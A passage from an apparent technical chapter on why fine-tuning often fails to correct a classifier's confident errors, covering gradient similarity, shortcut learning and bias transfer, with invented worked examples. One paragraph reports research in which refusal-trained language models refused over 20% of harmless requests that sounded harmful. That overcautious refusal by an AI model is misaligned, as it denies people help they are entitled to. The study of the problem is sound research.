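Most real cases are less clear-cut, because a degraded image usually keeps some of its information and a network can learn to use what is left, as it did with the blurred and pixelated images of Lee and colleagues. Errors that seem to come from the image can also come from a weakness of the model. Volkov and colleagues cropped the ImageNet validation images to each labelled object, leaving a third of the original picture on average. EVA-02's accuracy dropped from 91% on whole images to 58% on the crops. SigLIP2-g, which was trained on images with their captions, scored 89% on whole images and 71% on the crops.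 A good part of EVA-02's loss therefore came from the way it had learned, since the crops still contained enough for another model to recognise the object.

A label can also rest on evidence that was never in the input. Vasudevan and colleagues accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car only after they identified the city from a bridge in the background and looked up what the city's taxis and licence plates look like. Volkov and colleagues settled the species of a snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This is routine in medicine, where a biopsy may show that a growth is malignant when nothing in the scan distinguishes it from a benign one. The label is correct, but a network can learn nothing from it except to memorise that scan.

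### Sorting a sample of errors

Human review can separate these cases. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes an early version, in which raters sorted a model's apparent mistakes into clear mistakes, correct answers and undecidable cases. A team that wants to know what fine-tuning could achieve needs a few more categories, and could proceed like this:

1. Set the held-out data aside, then draw a random sample of confident errors from the rest.
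2. Ask several people to label each input again without seeing the old label or the model's answer. Let them choose more than one class, "none of these" or "can't tell". Hiding the model's answer matters because annotators tend to accept a class that someone proposes to them, as Penquitt and colleagues found for some of their datasets.
3. Where the reviewers side with the model, correct the label. Where they disagree with each other or choose several classes, keep all their votes.
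4. Where they can't tell, find out what the original label was based on and try a stronger model on the same input. People are not the upper limit here, since the best image classifiers now beat them on ImageNet. If the other model does no better than guessing, treat the information as missing.
5. Group the remaining errors by what seems to have gone wrong, such as the same pair of classes, the same scanner or the same misleading background. Count how many similar labelled examples the training part contains.

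The team should also review a random sample of the model's answers that match their labels, because an answer that matches a wrong label is counted as correct. The held-out labels need the same corrections as the training labels.

The result might look like this for a classifier of skin photographs. All the numbers are invented, including the team's rule that 20 similar examples are enough to make training worth trying.

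| What the review found | Errors out of 100 (invented) | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The label was wrong and the model right | 22 | Correct the label |
| Several answers are defensible | 14 | Keep every vote and aim for a confidence that matches them |
| No class on the list fits | 5 | Add a class, or send such inputs to a person |
| The photograph lacks the needed detail | 13 | Lower the confidence, or take a better photograph |
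| Real error, fewer than 20 similar examples | 18 | Collect more examples of that kind |
| Real error, at least 20 similar examples | 28 | Fine-tune |

Training has a reasonable chance of correcting 28 of the 100 errors, plus or minus about nine because of the sample size. If it corrected all 28 and changed nothing else, the recorded count would fall only to 72, and a team that had skipped the review would probably consider that a failure. Leaving the 22 wrong labels in place could make the result look better, because a network that also learned to repeat them would bring the count down to 50. But that network would now be wrong on 22 photographs that it used to get right.

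## How correcting one error changes the answers to other inputs

In the invented review of skin photographs, 28 errors seemed worth training on because each had at least 20 similar labelled examples. The reviewers judged similarity by eye, but training depends on how similar the network's features and gradients are for two inputs.

Fine-tuning minimises the loss on labelled inputs only. An error on an unlabelled input adds nothing to that loss, however confident the model is. The model's answer to that input changes only because the model uses the same weights for the labelled inputs. This change can be calculated exactly for a very simple classifier and approximately for a large network.

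### Logistic regression

Logistic regression has no hidden layers. It multiplies each feature of the input by a weight and adds up the results to get a single logit:

z = w · x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_d x_d

For a model that reads scans, the probability of "malignant" is then p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which is softmax for two classes with the logit of "benign" fixed at 0. The output layer of a neural network works the same way on the features from its last hidden layer, so the analysis also applies when a team trains only that layer.

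The gradient of the loss on the logit is p − y, as before, where y is 1 for a malignant scan and 0 for a benign one. Raising the weight w_i by a small amount raises the logit by x_i times that amount, so the gradient on the weights is (p − y)x, and a training step gives

new w = w − η(p − y)x

Every step therefore adds a multiple of a training input to the weights. After any number of steps on n labelled scans, the total change is a weighted sum of those n inputs. The set of all such sums is called the span of the inputs. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) point out in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that, as a result, fine-tuning never changes the weights in any direction at right angles to all the training inputs.

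Suppose one feature is 1 for scans with a metal implant and 0 for all others, and the original training gave it a weight of 4 towards "malignant". If none of the labelled scans shows an implant, this feature is 0 in all of them, so the gradient on its weight is also 0. Further training on these scans leaves the weight unchanged, and the model will still add 4 to the logit for the next patient with an implant.

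With few labels, training the output layer alone changes nothing in many directions. The ResNet-50 network in the ImageCLEF task has 2,048 features in its last hidden layer, and the 480 labelled images span at most 480 dimensions, so at least 1,568 dimensions are unaffected. The share of errors that survive can be much smaller than this suggests, because most of the variation between real images may lie in a few directions that the labelled images cover. Salman and colleagues also found the effect in deep image networks, where it was weaker when they trained all the layers.

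The rule does not hold exactly under some common training settings. Weight decay also shrinks weights that get no gradient from the data. The Adam optimizer rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its updates are no longer exact multiples of the inputs. Neither helps much with the implant, because a gradient of 0 is still 0 after rescaling and weight decay would take a long time to shrink a weight of 4.

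### One labelled error and one unlabelled error

Suppose the model calls two benign scans malignant, each with a logit of 3.9, which gives a confidence of 0.98. The team has a label for only one. Both feature vectors have length 1, so their dot product equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Training on the labelled scan moves its logit from 3.9 to −3.9, a change of −7.8, and the model now classifies it as benign with confidence 0.98. Because every update to the weights was a multiple of that scan's feature vector, the unlabelled scan's logit changes by −7.8 times the cosine between the two scans' feature vectors.

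| Cosine between the scans | Final logit of the unlabelled scan | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −3.12 | Benign | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Tie | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | Malignant | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 3.12 | Malignant | 0.96 |
| −0.1 | 4.68 | Malignant | 0.99 |

The model gets the unlabelled scan right only if the cosine is above 0.5. Its confidence in the wrong answer falls below a threshold of 0.9 once the cosine is above 0.22. At a cosine of 0.1 the model is still confidently wrong, and with a negative cosine it becomes more confident in the wrong answer.

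Training longer on the same label does little to correct the unlabelled scan. With a learning rate of 1, the model gets the labelled scan right after 5 steps but needs about 50 more to bring its logit down to −3.9, because the gradient shrinks from 0.98 to 0.02. Correcting the unlabelled scan at a cosine of 0.1 would require lowering the labelled scan's logit to −35.1, which would take more than 10^15 steps because the gradient becomes so small.

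A labelled confident error gets a large gradient, so training corrects it quickly, but this does not clear confident errors in general. An unlabelled error gets only a share of that correction, in proportion to how similar its input is to the labelled one, and the correction stops when the labelled error is fixed.

Extra labels help if they add information that the existing labels lack. Ten copies of the labelled scan would do no more than one, because correcting one corrects them all. But suppose ten labelled errors are at right angles to one another and each has a cosine of 0.1 with the unlabelled scan. Correcting each one would lower the unlabelled scan's logit by 0.78, and correcting all ten would bring it to −3.9.

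Similar inputs with the opposite label limit how far a correction spreads. Suppose the labelled data also includes a malignant scan with a logit of 3.9, and all three scans have cosines of 0.9 with one another. Training now has to move the benign labelled scan to −3.9 while keeping the malignant one at 3.9. The only combination of the two inputs that does this is −41.05 times the benign one plus 36.95 times the malignant one. The correction therefore reaches the unlabelled scan only through what the two benign scans share and the malignant one lacks. The unlabelled scan moves by 0.9 × (−41.05 + 36.95) = −3.69, which leaves it at 0.21, still wrong but with a confidence of only 0.55. Without the malignant scan, the same cosine of 0.9 was enough to correct it.

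### The formula for a whole network

In a deep network, fine-tuning also changes the features, so the cosine between them no longer settles the matter. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this case with a formula for a single training step. Let u be the training input and o any other input. To a first approximation, the log-probabilities on o change by

−η × A(o) × K(o, u) × G(u)

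The derivation uses the chain rule twice. The training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss on u. This gradient is the product of the loss's gradient with respect to u's logits and the gradient of those logits with respect to the weights. The step also shifts o's logits, by an amount that depends on how sensitive they are to the same weights. Softmax then turns the shifted logits into probabilities.

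G(u) is p − y, the difference between the model's probabilities and the label on u. It shrinks toward zero as the model fits u. In the example above, it fell from 0.98 to 0.02.

K(o, u), called the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures the similarity of o and u. For each pair of classes, it contains the dot product of the gradient of one class's logit on o and the gradient of the other class's logit on u, both taken with respect to the weights. The product is large if the weight changes that move one logit also move the other. In logistic regression, the gradient of the logit is the input, so K is the dot product of the two inputs. In a deep network, K is a sum over layers. A fully connected layer contributes the similarity of the signals that enter it, multiplied by the similarity of how the logits depend on its outputs. Two images can therefore share many features in a layer and still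 have little effect on each other, if their logits depend on that layer's outputs in different ways.

A(o) depends on the model's current confidence on o. It subtracts from each logit's change the average change, weighted by the current probabilities, because probabilities must sum to 1. As a result, the probability of a confident answer is hard to change. With two possible answers, a step that lowers one answer's logit by 1 relative to the other's reduces a confidence of 0.50 to 0.27, but a confidence of 0.98 only to 0.95.

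*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) illustrates the formula with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network also gave a higher probability of "4" to an image of a 9, while its output for an image of a 0 barely changed. A correction can therefore spread to inputs where it is wrong. The effect built up over many steps, then faded as the network learned to tell 4s from 9s. Learning this required labelled 9s in the training data.

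### How a large network memorizes a small dataset

The same algebra explains how a network can fit every label it gets without learning anything general. In the earlier example of 480 images with 2,048 features each, some set of output weights can produce any chosen combination of logits, unless one image's features are an exact weighted sum of the others'. The output layer alone could therefore fit the correct labels or random ones. Training all of ResNet-50's roughly 25 million weights makes fitting even easier.

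In the extreme case, the features of different images are unrelated. The cosine between two random directions in 2,048 dimensions is typically about 0.02 in magnitude and is equally likely to be positive or negative. Correcting one labelled error of the kind above would therefore shift the logit of an unlabelled one by about 0.17 in either direction. Correcting 100 of them would shift it by only about 1.7, because the individual shifts mostly cancel. An unlabelled error with a logit of 3.9 would end up at around 2.2 or 5.6, with a confidence of 0.90 or 0.996. The model would reach perfect accuracy on the training data, but about half of its confident errors on new inputs would have become more confident.

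Trained networks do better than that, because their features reflect the classes they learned. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compares the gradients of 100 images from MNIST and from CIFAR-10 before and after training. It reports that training aligned the gradients of images with the same label and made those of images with different labels less alike. This helps when the features put an operational input near others of its class. But a confident error is probably an input that the features put near the wrong class. Its closest neighbours may then include many correct examples of that class, which would keep fine-tuning from correcting the error, as the malignant scan did.

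Ren's thesis tracks memorization during training in a small network, using artificial data with three classes. Some examples had a different label from their neighbours. Early in training, the network moved its prediction for such an example towards the neighbours' class, because the neighbours' gaps were large and their combined push outweighed that of the example's own label. As the network fitted the neighbours, their push faded. The example's own gap was still large, so the network reversed direction and learned its label. By the end of training, a labelled error with no similar examples nearby is likewise affected only by its own label, and the network fits it as an exception.

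Kang, Setlur and colleagues write in *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Mathematical Reasoning?* that large language models also fit their fine-tuning data very well but often struggle on unseen examples.

### Measured similarity in language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), so it is a classifier with one class per token, and the formula applies to each prediction. Researchers can therefore test whether a correction spreads more to inputs whose gradients are similar to those of the corrected input.

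In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) changed single facts in language models. In one example, they changed Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian, after which the model should also say that he speaks Arabic. Before each change, they computed the cosine between the gradients for the changed fact and a related fact. When the cosine was higher, the change tended to carry over better to the related fact, with a correlation of up to r = 0.85.

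Gradient similarity is also consistent with the edited models' mistakes. The models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of a statement and its negation were very similar. Edits made in one language mostly failed to carry over to another, and the cosines between the gradients in different languages were close to zero. But Qin and colleagues used editing methods that change a few chosen weights, not ordinary fine-tuning. Their data also fall into two clusters, successful and unsuccessful edits, which can produce a high correlation even if the cosine predicts little within each cluster.

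In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Lu, Xu and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train three language models on 20,000 everyday instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of harmful requests, but all three also refused over 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The measured K between the harmful requests and the harmless ones that sounded harmful was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training.

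Lu and colleagues then reduced this similarity by training the models, before teaching them to refuse, to give harmful requests different internal features from harmless requests that sound harmful. This reduced the unnecessary refusals and kept most of the protection against harmful requests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the similarity contributes to unnecessary refusals, although the extra stage also gave the models labelled examples of harmful-sounding requests, which may have helped in other ways.

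### Which known facts support new ones

In a larger study, *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested whether one can predict before fine-tuning how far new labels will spread. They started from relations that language models have already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and assigned each continent an arbitrary animal, for instance a crab for Europe and a zebra for Asia. They then fine-tuned a model on the animals of some places, without mentioning continents, and tested it on the rest. A model that has learned "crab" for Paris can get Munich right only if it treats the two cities as similar.

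Their predictor was how well a linear classifier could identify a place's continent from the model's representation of that place before fine-tuning. They fitted the classifier on some places and tested it on others. It can succeed on the other places only if places on the same continent share some direction in the features. By the span argument, that shared direction is why training on the label for Paris also changes the answer for Munich.

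Mehri and Schütze tested 70 relations on eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In each model, the linear score correlated with accuracy on the held-out subjects at r = 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts, how common the subjects were in training text, the number of answers, and the number of training subjects. Recall was a weaker predictor of this accuracy, at 0.63 to 0.74. So a model may recall that Munich is in Europe but be unable to use that fact when it learns something new.

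Every model reached 100% accuracy on the training subjects, so the relations differed only in how far the labels spread to other subjects. Mehri and Schütze also translated each wrong answer back to the answer it stood for, so that "zebra" for Munich became "Asia", and checked whether the linear classifier had ranked that answer among its top three. It had for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the errors at random. The classifier's ranking may therefore help explain some errors, but most still need another explanation.

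The result can be applied to confident errors, but with some caution. The animals were new labels, so the model had no earlier answer for them, whereas a model that makes a confident error already strongly favours a wrong answer. The study also measured accuracy, not confidence, and it compared relations that differed in linearity without changing the linearity of any of them.

### Facts that a model memorizes but cannot use

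In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) set a harder test, in which the model has to combine two new facts. For example, they taught models that a certain gene is expressed in the embryo and that a certain drug targets this gene, then asked which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. Before training, the models could answer about 4% to 5% of the questions about single biomedical facts.

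After fine-tuning on 1,000 such facts, six models recalled around 99% of them but answered only 8% to 18% of the combined questions correctly. More data did not help one model, which recalled at least 98% of the facts whether it was trained on 100 or 10,000, but never answered more than 18% of the combined questions correctly. Results were much better, at 77% to 87%, for questions that asked which gene two drugs had in common, where the model had already learned to give the same answer for each drug separately.

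Dai and colleagues attribute part of the failure to the vanishing gradient. In some of their runs, the model learned to combine facts several passes through the data after memorizing them. In others it never did, because the loss had become too small to change the network further.

They also looked for the missing information inside the network. While a model processed a combined question, they copied its internal state for the entity named in the question (here, the embryo) from one layer to another. They counted a question as solved if any of the hundreds of possible pairs of layers gave the right answer. By this generous measure, the models solved 32% to 54% of the combined biomedical questions, so the networks had stored the facts in a form that their later processing did not use. A control that copied states from unrelated questions solved 15% to 19% on three of the models, but it made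 far fewer attempts because it copied only between matching layers.

A change in training supports the vanishing-gradient explanation more directly. Dai and colleagues added a second term to the loss, which pulled the entity's state in a middle layer towards its state in a later one. This term kept changing the network after it had memorized the facts, and it raised accuracy on combined questions from 9.6% to 18.7% in one model and from 13.2% to 15.7% in another. A vanishing gradient therefore seems to be part of the problem, but both models still got more than 80% of the questions wrong. Combining facts in a single answer is also difficult in itself. Asking the three Qwen models to write out the intermediate step raised their accuracy from 8–12% to 13–39%, with no further training.

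### Where the one-step formula breaks down

The formula is exact only for infinitely small steps. It leaves out terms that grow with the square of the learning rate, so a large step can have effects it does not predict. It also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam's rescaling comes between the two gradients in K, so inputs with similar raw gradients may affect each other more or less than the formula suggests.

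The main difficulty over many steps is that K itself changes. It changes a lot when a network learns from scratch, as the comparison of MNIST and CIFAR-10 gradients showed, but fine-tuning seems to change it less. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) found that K grew or shrank during fine-tuning of language models but kept nearly the same pattern; the cosine similarity between its initial and later values stayed above 0.99. When K keeps its pattern, the initial similarities remain a good guide to which inputs affect one another.

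This stability is not guaranteed. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) proves a limit on how far a fine-tuned model can drift from its linear approximation, which treats the gradients as fixed. The limit grows with training time and applies when training includes a penalty for moving away from the original weights. A very strong penalty keeps the model so close to its starting point that it learns the new task poorly. Drift can also be useful, because changes to the features can separate inputs that used to look alike or bring together errors that had little in common. A calculation with the original features would miss both effects.

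An accurate forecast of how fine-tuning will change a model's answers may still reveal little about how the choice of training data affects them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used gradients at the starting weights to predict how far fine-tuning would move a language model's scores on a set of test prompts. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at about r = 0.79, both after 20 steps and after a full pass through the data. But predictions made for one training set worked nearly as well for a different one. They mostly reflected that scores on some prompts move more easily than others, whatever the model is trained on.

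## Which labelled examples remove an error

The most direct way to see how the choice of training data matters is to fine-tune the same model on different sets of examples and compare the results. Such experiments are easiest to interpret when the researchers know why the model is wrong. Often the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it in the task. For example, if most training photographs of boats show open water, a network can learn to answer "boat" for any photograph with open water, and may then confidently label a duck on a lake as a boat. Further training corrects this only if using the shortcut raises the loss on the new data.

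### New data that reward the shortcut

Correct labels do not guarantee that fine-tuning will remove an error. In *Stable but Wrong*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet network on 275 chest X-rays to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. They chose the images so that the X-ray beam had passed from front to back in every patient with an enlarged heart, and from back to front in every healthy one. The network reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 97.9% on 48 validation images with the same pattern. On 53 test images with the pattern reversed, its accuracy was 39.6%, which is worse than guessing. Every label was right, but the direction of the beam predicted the label perfectly, so the network could fit the training data without learning what an enlarged heart looks like. Validation did not reveal the problem because those images contained no exceptions to the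 pattern either.

Zhang and colleagues created this perfect pattern by selecting images, and patterns in real data are usually less extreme. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes a chest X-ray network in which one component responded to annotations in the corner of the image. It responded to them on 123 test images before the whole network was fine-tuned, and still did on 121 of them afterwards. The annotations also predicted the label in the fine-tuning data, so using them did not increase the loss. These counts do not measure how many diagnoses were wrong.

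A hospital that labels all its own scans can easily end up in the same position. If staff use a portable machine mainly for the sickest patients, the look of its images predicts illness throughout the hospital's data. A network that learns this shortcut is wrong mostly about the few healthy patients scanned on that machine, and only those scans provide evidence against the shortcut.

### New data without the shortcut

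Salman and colleagues explained why fine-tuning leaves some directions of the weights unchanged, and they tested the idea by planting a shortcut. They added a small yellow square to some of ImageNet's dog photographs and trained a network on the modified dataset. They then fine-tuned the network on other image datasets without the square, and measured how often adding the square to a correctly classified test image made the network misclassify it.

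When Salman and colleagues retrained only the last layer, the square still caused errors on every dataset they tried. Training every layer weakened the effect but did not remove it from ResNet-18, their main network. The other architectures they tried were less sensitive to the square. Putting the square on more of the dog photographs made the original network more sensitive to it, but they found no clear relation between the number of marked photographs and the sensitivity that remained after fine-tuning. A team therefore can't assume that fine-tuning alone will remove a weak shortcut.

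Natural shortcuts behave similarly. An ordinary ImageNet network is more likely to predict "tennis ball" when an image contains a yellow circle. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned such a network on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis balls, and pasted yellow circles onto the test images. The network's predictions shifted heavily towards one CIFAR-10 class, while a network trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch was not affected. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, ten times as many as the largest operational dataset in Li and colleagues' study. The additional images did not help because training on them did not penalise the network for relying on yellow circles.

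In another test, a network first learned to tell dogs from cats on photographs in which people appeared only with dogs. Salman and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 970 photographs of cats and dogs without people. Having a person in the photograph still strongly affected its answers, whichever layers they fine-tuned.

### Balanced data

The obvious remedy is to include the misleading feature in the new data, uncorrelated with the label. Salman and colleagues added the yellow square to fine-tuning images at random across all classes. Training all layers on these images removed the effect, but retraining only the last layer did not fully remove it. The last layer can only combine the features it receives. If the square alters features the network also needs for recognising objects, the last layer probably can't discount the square's effect without losing useful information.

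Balancing the data worked less well for faces. Salman and colleagues trained a network to judge whether a person was old or young, using 10,000 portraits in which 80% of the old people were men and 80% of the young people were women. The network learned to associate men with old age. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 other portraits, with 2,500 from each combination of age and gender, so 5,000 showed old women or young men and contradicted this association. Even when they fine-tuned all layers, the network's accuracy still depended more on gender than the accuracy of a network originally trained on balanced data.

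### How much the data have to change

Wang and Russakovsky (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*. They trained a network to recognise gender in portraits of celebrities, then fine-tuned all its layers to recognise other attributes, such as earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in the false positive rate, which is how often the network reports an attribute that the person does not have. For comparison, they fine-tuned networks that had first been trained to recognise something less tied to gender, such as hats.

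With 1,024 fine-tuning images, starting from the gender network increased the bias for only 4 of 11 attributes. For earrings, the difference between the starting networks disappeared at around 512 images, and for bags under the eyes at around 4,096. These figures are rough, since earrings were still among the four attributes with extra bias at 1,024 images.

Wang and Russakovsky found that the amount of bias an attribute inherited was partly explained by its correlation with gender in the fine-tuning data and by its salience, meaning how easily a network learns it compared with gender. For example, bags under the eyes are subtle and gender is easy to recognise, so a network with few examples tends to rely on gender. The estimates come from only 22 observations and have wide margins of error, so they are better evidence that these properties matter than of how much they matter.

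They then raised the share of women among people with bags under their eyes in the 1,024 fine-tuning images. In the test images, this share was 20%. The table shows the results for a network pre-trained without labels on general images. AUC is the probability that the network gives a random person with the attribute a higher score than a random person without it.

| Share of women among people with bags under the eyes | AUC, new images | Gap in false positive rate, new images | AUC, reweighted images | Gap in false positive rate, reweighted images |
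|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (as in the test) | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

Wang and Russakovsky reduced the gap more by collecting different images than by giving extra weight to the images they already had. Reweighting makes each unusual image count for more but adds no new faces, and a network can memorise a few heavily weighted faces without changing how it treats others. When the researchers had only 128 images, they needed larger changes in the share of women.

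At 40%, the smaller gap came with a slightly lower AUC. Gender predicted bags under the eyes in the test images, so a network that stopped using it lost some information. That loss matters if the correlation will still hold when the network is in use, but not if it comes only from how the data were collected.

A small change in the fine-tuning data also helped with objects whose appearance was poorly covered in the original training data. Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a network trained on ImageNet, using 128 photographs of household objects, and tested it on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes around the world. When 10% of the fine-tuning photographs came from Dollar Street, the network's top five answers included the right object in 8.4% of cases. Replacing about 13 more ordinary photographs with Dollar Street ones, which brought the share to 20%, raised this to 21.7%.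 That helped more than keeping the share at 10% and starting from a network trained on geographically diverse images, which reached 13.1%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues found more persistent bias because Salman's team froze most of the network. This explanation fits the yellow square results, where balanced data worked once all layers could change. It doesn't explain the gender and age results, where the bias persisted even when Salman and colleagues trained every layer on 10,000 balanced faces. Wang and Russakovsky needed less than half as many images for bags under the eyes.

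A more likely explanation for that result is that the original networks had learned different things. Wang and Russakovsky's network could already recognise gender, but it learned to connect gender with earrings or bags under the eyes only from the fine-tuning data, so changing those data changed the connection. Salman and colleagues' network had already learned to use gender when judging age, and fine-tuning kept the same task. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a deployed model that already makes confident errors is more like the network that judged age, and it may need more than 512 or 4,096 images.

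The results also disagree partly because the misleading feature was sometimes missing from the fine-tuning data. Wang and Russakovsky's portraits always included both men and women, so some of them contradicted any link between gender and the attribute. Salman and colleagues' fine-tuning images often lacked the feature entirely, and such images cannot directly contradict its link to a label, however many there are.

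Adding data can even make an inherited bias more visible if the new data strongly support it. Wang and Russakovsky selected everyday photographs in which the objects correlated closely with people's gender. Using 10,000 of these photographs instead of 1,000 widened the difference in bias between a network that had first learned gender and one that had not. They suggest that the correlation was so strong that using it kept lowering the loss.

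### Counting the examples for and against a shortcut

The earlier metal implant example shows why the balance of examples matters. The model gives an implant a weight of 4 towards "malignant". Suppose the labelled data include 40 scans with an implant, 36 malignant and 4 benign, and no other feature helps to separate them. As with images on which annotators disagree, the loss is smallest when the probability p the model gives to "malignant" equals the share of malignant labels, here 36 out of 40, or 0.9. The weight therefore falls from 4 to ln(36/4), or about 2.2. The model becomes less confident, but it still gives a benign scan with an implant a 90% probability of being malignant. As before, adding scans without implants does not change this weight. Adding 32 benign scans with implants lowers p to 0.5 and the weight to 0.

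With s examples that support the shortcut and c that contradict it, training on this simple model leads to

p = s / (s + c)

so the confidence falls below 0.9 only when c is more than a ninth of s. The number of counterexamples therefore has to be judged against the number of examples that support the shortcut, not against the size of the whole dataset.

A real network can do better or worse than this formula. If it learns other features that separate benign from malignant scans, it may stop using the implant even though most scans with implants still show malignant growths. Or it may memorise the four benign scans as exceptions and keep using the implant for all other scans. Counting each of these four scans nine times would balance the formula but not make them any harder to memorise.

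The calculation also assumes that the implant is misleading. If 90% of future patients with implants have malignant growths, and the scan contains no better evidence, 0.9 is the right confidence. Adding benign scans until the two groups are equal would make the model underestimate the risk.

### Counterexamples compared with the same images

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of counterexamples more directly by giving a control group the same images without the misleading feature. They first trained a CIFAR-10 classifier normally, then continued training with a faint four-by-four-pixel marker in the corner of the automobile images. After this, adding the marker to test images of other objects changed 33.5% of the network's answers, up from 1.2%. The network also recognised only 48.3% of automobiles without the marker.

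To correct the error, they continued training with 10, 50 or 200 labelled images added. About half showed other objects with the marker and their true labels, and the rest showed automobiles without it. The main control used the same images without the marker, and another used random images. Before this training, the share of answers that changed when the marker was added to a test image was 0.335. The table shows how far that share fell.

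| Images added | Counterexamples | Same images without the marker | Random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.137 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| 50 | 0.234 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
| 200 | 0.277 | 0.078 | 0.081 |

The counterexamples helped more as their number grew, but the ordinary images did not. The control groups therefore probably improved because of the 5,000 other training images that Zhang and colleagues mixed into every pass, not because of the added ones. With 50 added images, the two main groups differed only in whether about 25 of those images carried the marker, yet the effect was more than two and a half times as large with counterexamples. The counterexamples did better than the control in all five repeats.

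The counterexamples did not remove the shortcut completely. With 50 counterexamples, the marker still changed about 10% of the answers, and with 200 about 6%, compared with 1.2% for the network that had never learned the shortcut. Accuracy on automobiles without the marker recovered strongly, to 80.5% with 50 counterexamples. Zhang and colleagues counted changed answers at any confidence, so the remaining errors could have high or low confidence.

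The marker was also unusually easy to correct for. It looked the same and appeared in the same place every time, so each counterexample was relevant to every other marked image. The visible effects of a portable scanner vary more from image to image, so a team would probably need more examples to cover them.

Zhang and colleagues also gave the counterexamples to the network that had never learned the shortcut. Overall accuracy did not fall by more than one percentage point in any run. So a team that suspects the wrong feature may lose little by adding a few dozen counterexamples, provided the feature is irrelevant to the task.

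### Why random data can miss the error

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a program that searches for the best of many possible designs, each described by five numbers between 0 and 1. The program predicts a design's quality from the designs it has already tried, relying mostly on similar ones. In 19 runs, after 332 trials, it rated designs in region A above those in region B, although B was better on average. Zhang and colleagues then added true measurements to its data and checked whether the ranking changed.

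| Measurements added | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random designs: runs corrected | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Designs near B: runs corrected | 13 of 19 | 16 of 19 | 19 of 19 | 19 of 19 |

Random measurements are unlikely to fall in the right place. A region that covers a fifth of the range in each of five dimensions takes up only 0.2^5, or 0.032%, of the space. Ten random designs would have a 0.3% chance of including one from that region. A team that labels operational data at random to find examples of a rare mistake faces the same difficulty.

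The measurements near B corrected the ranking without a matching improvement in the program's predictions elsewhere, so a team that looked only at average error could have missed the correction. The difference between random and relevant data is larger here than for images, partly because this kind of model learns little about one region from measurements in distant ones. Zhang and colleagues included only runs in which the program preferred A and had not found another region better than A, so the 19 corrections don't show how often such an error occurs.

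### Corrections in language models

Language models can learn shortcuts from the familiar content of a question. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) fine-tuned a model with 3 billion parameters on reasoning problems. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed on logic problems whose content went against common sense or made no sense. It did much better after training on problems whose events had been changed so that familiar content no longer predicted the answer. As with the marker, a small dataset of such examples was enough, in this case only 100 or 200.

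For most of a language model's mistakes, nobody knows what the misleading link is. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from the failures. Its program searches for questions that a model gets wrong by trying new topics or varying questions the model has already failed. It then groups similar failures and uses another language model to describe what they have in common.

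Huang and colleagues trained two models on these failures. To prevent forgetting, they mixed in questions that the models had answered correctly. Accuracy on the kind of question the models tended to fail rose with training set size up to about 150 to 200 examples, then fell slightly. Accuracy on ordinary benchmark questions stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that the larger sets contained many redundant failures, which pulled the models towards narrow patterns.

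Huang and colleagues did not compare training on failures with training on an equal number of random questions, so their encouraging result does not show that training on failures works better. Some of the gain may also come from test questions that are close variants of training questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to each question and training makes the correct ones more likely. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same failures could give different results.

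In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) had less success with ordinary fine-tuning on corrections. They collected two models' wrong solutions to mathematics problems and cut each solution off just after the error. The models had 4 and 8 billion parameters. A copy of the same model, given the worked solution and a hint about the repair, then continued from the error to a correct answer. They trained each model on 100 or 82 such corrections and tested it on 25 or 20 other problems, without worked solutions or hints.

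The models learned something about corrections in general. For the smaller model, the average loss per token on the held-out corrections fell from 0.414 to 0.361, so the typical probability it gave the actual next token rose from 66% to 70%. But the models did not reliably solve more problems. The comparison group in the table learned by imitating a copy of the model that could see the worked solution, without training on the corrections.

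| Model and starting point | Before training | Comparison group | Trained only on corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
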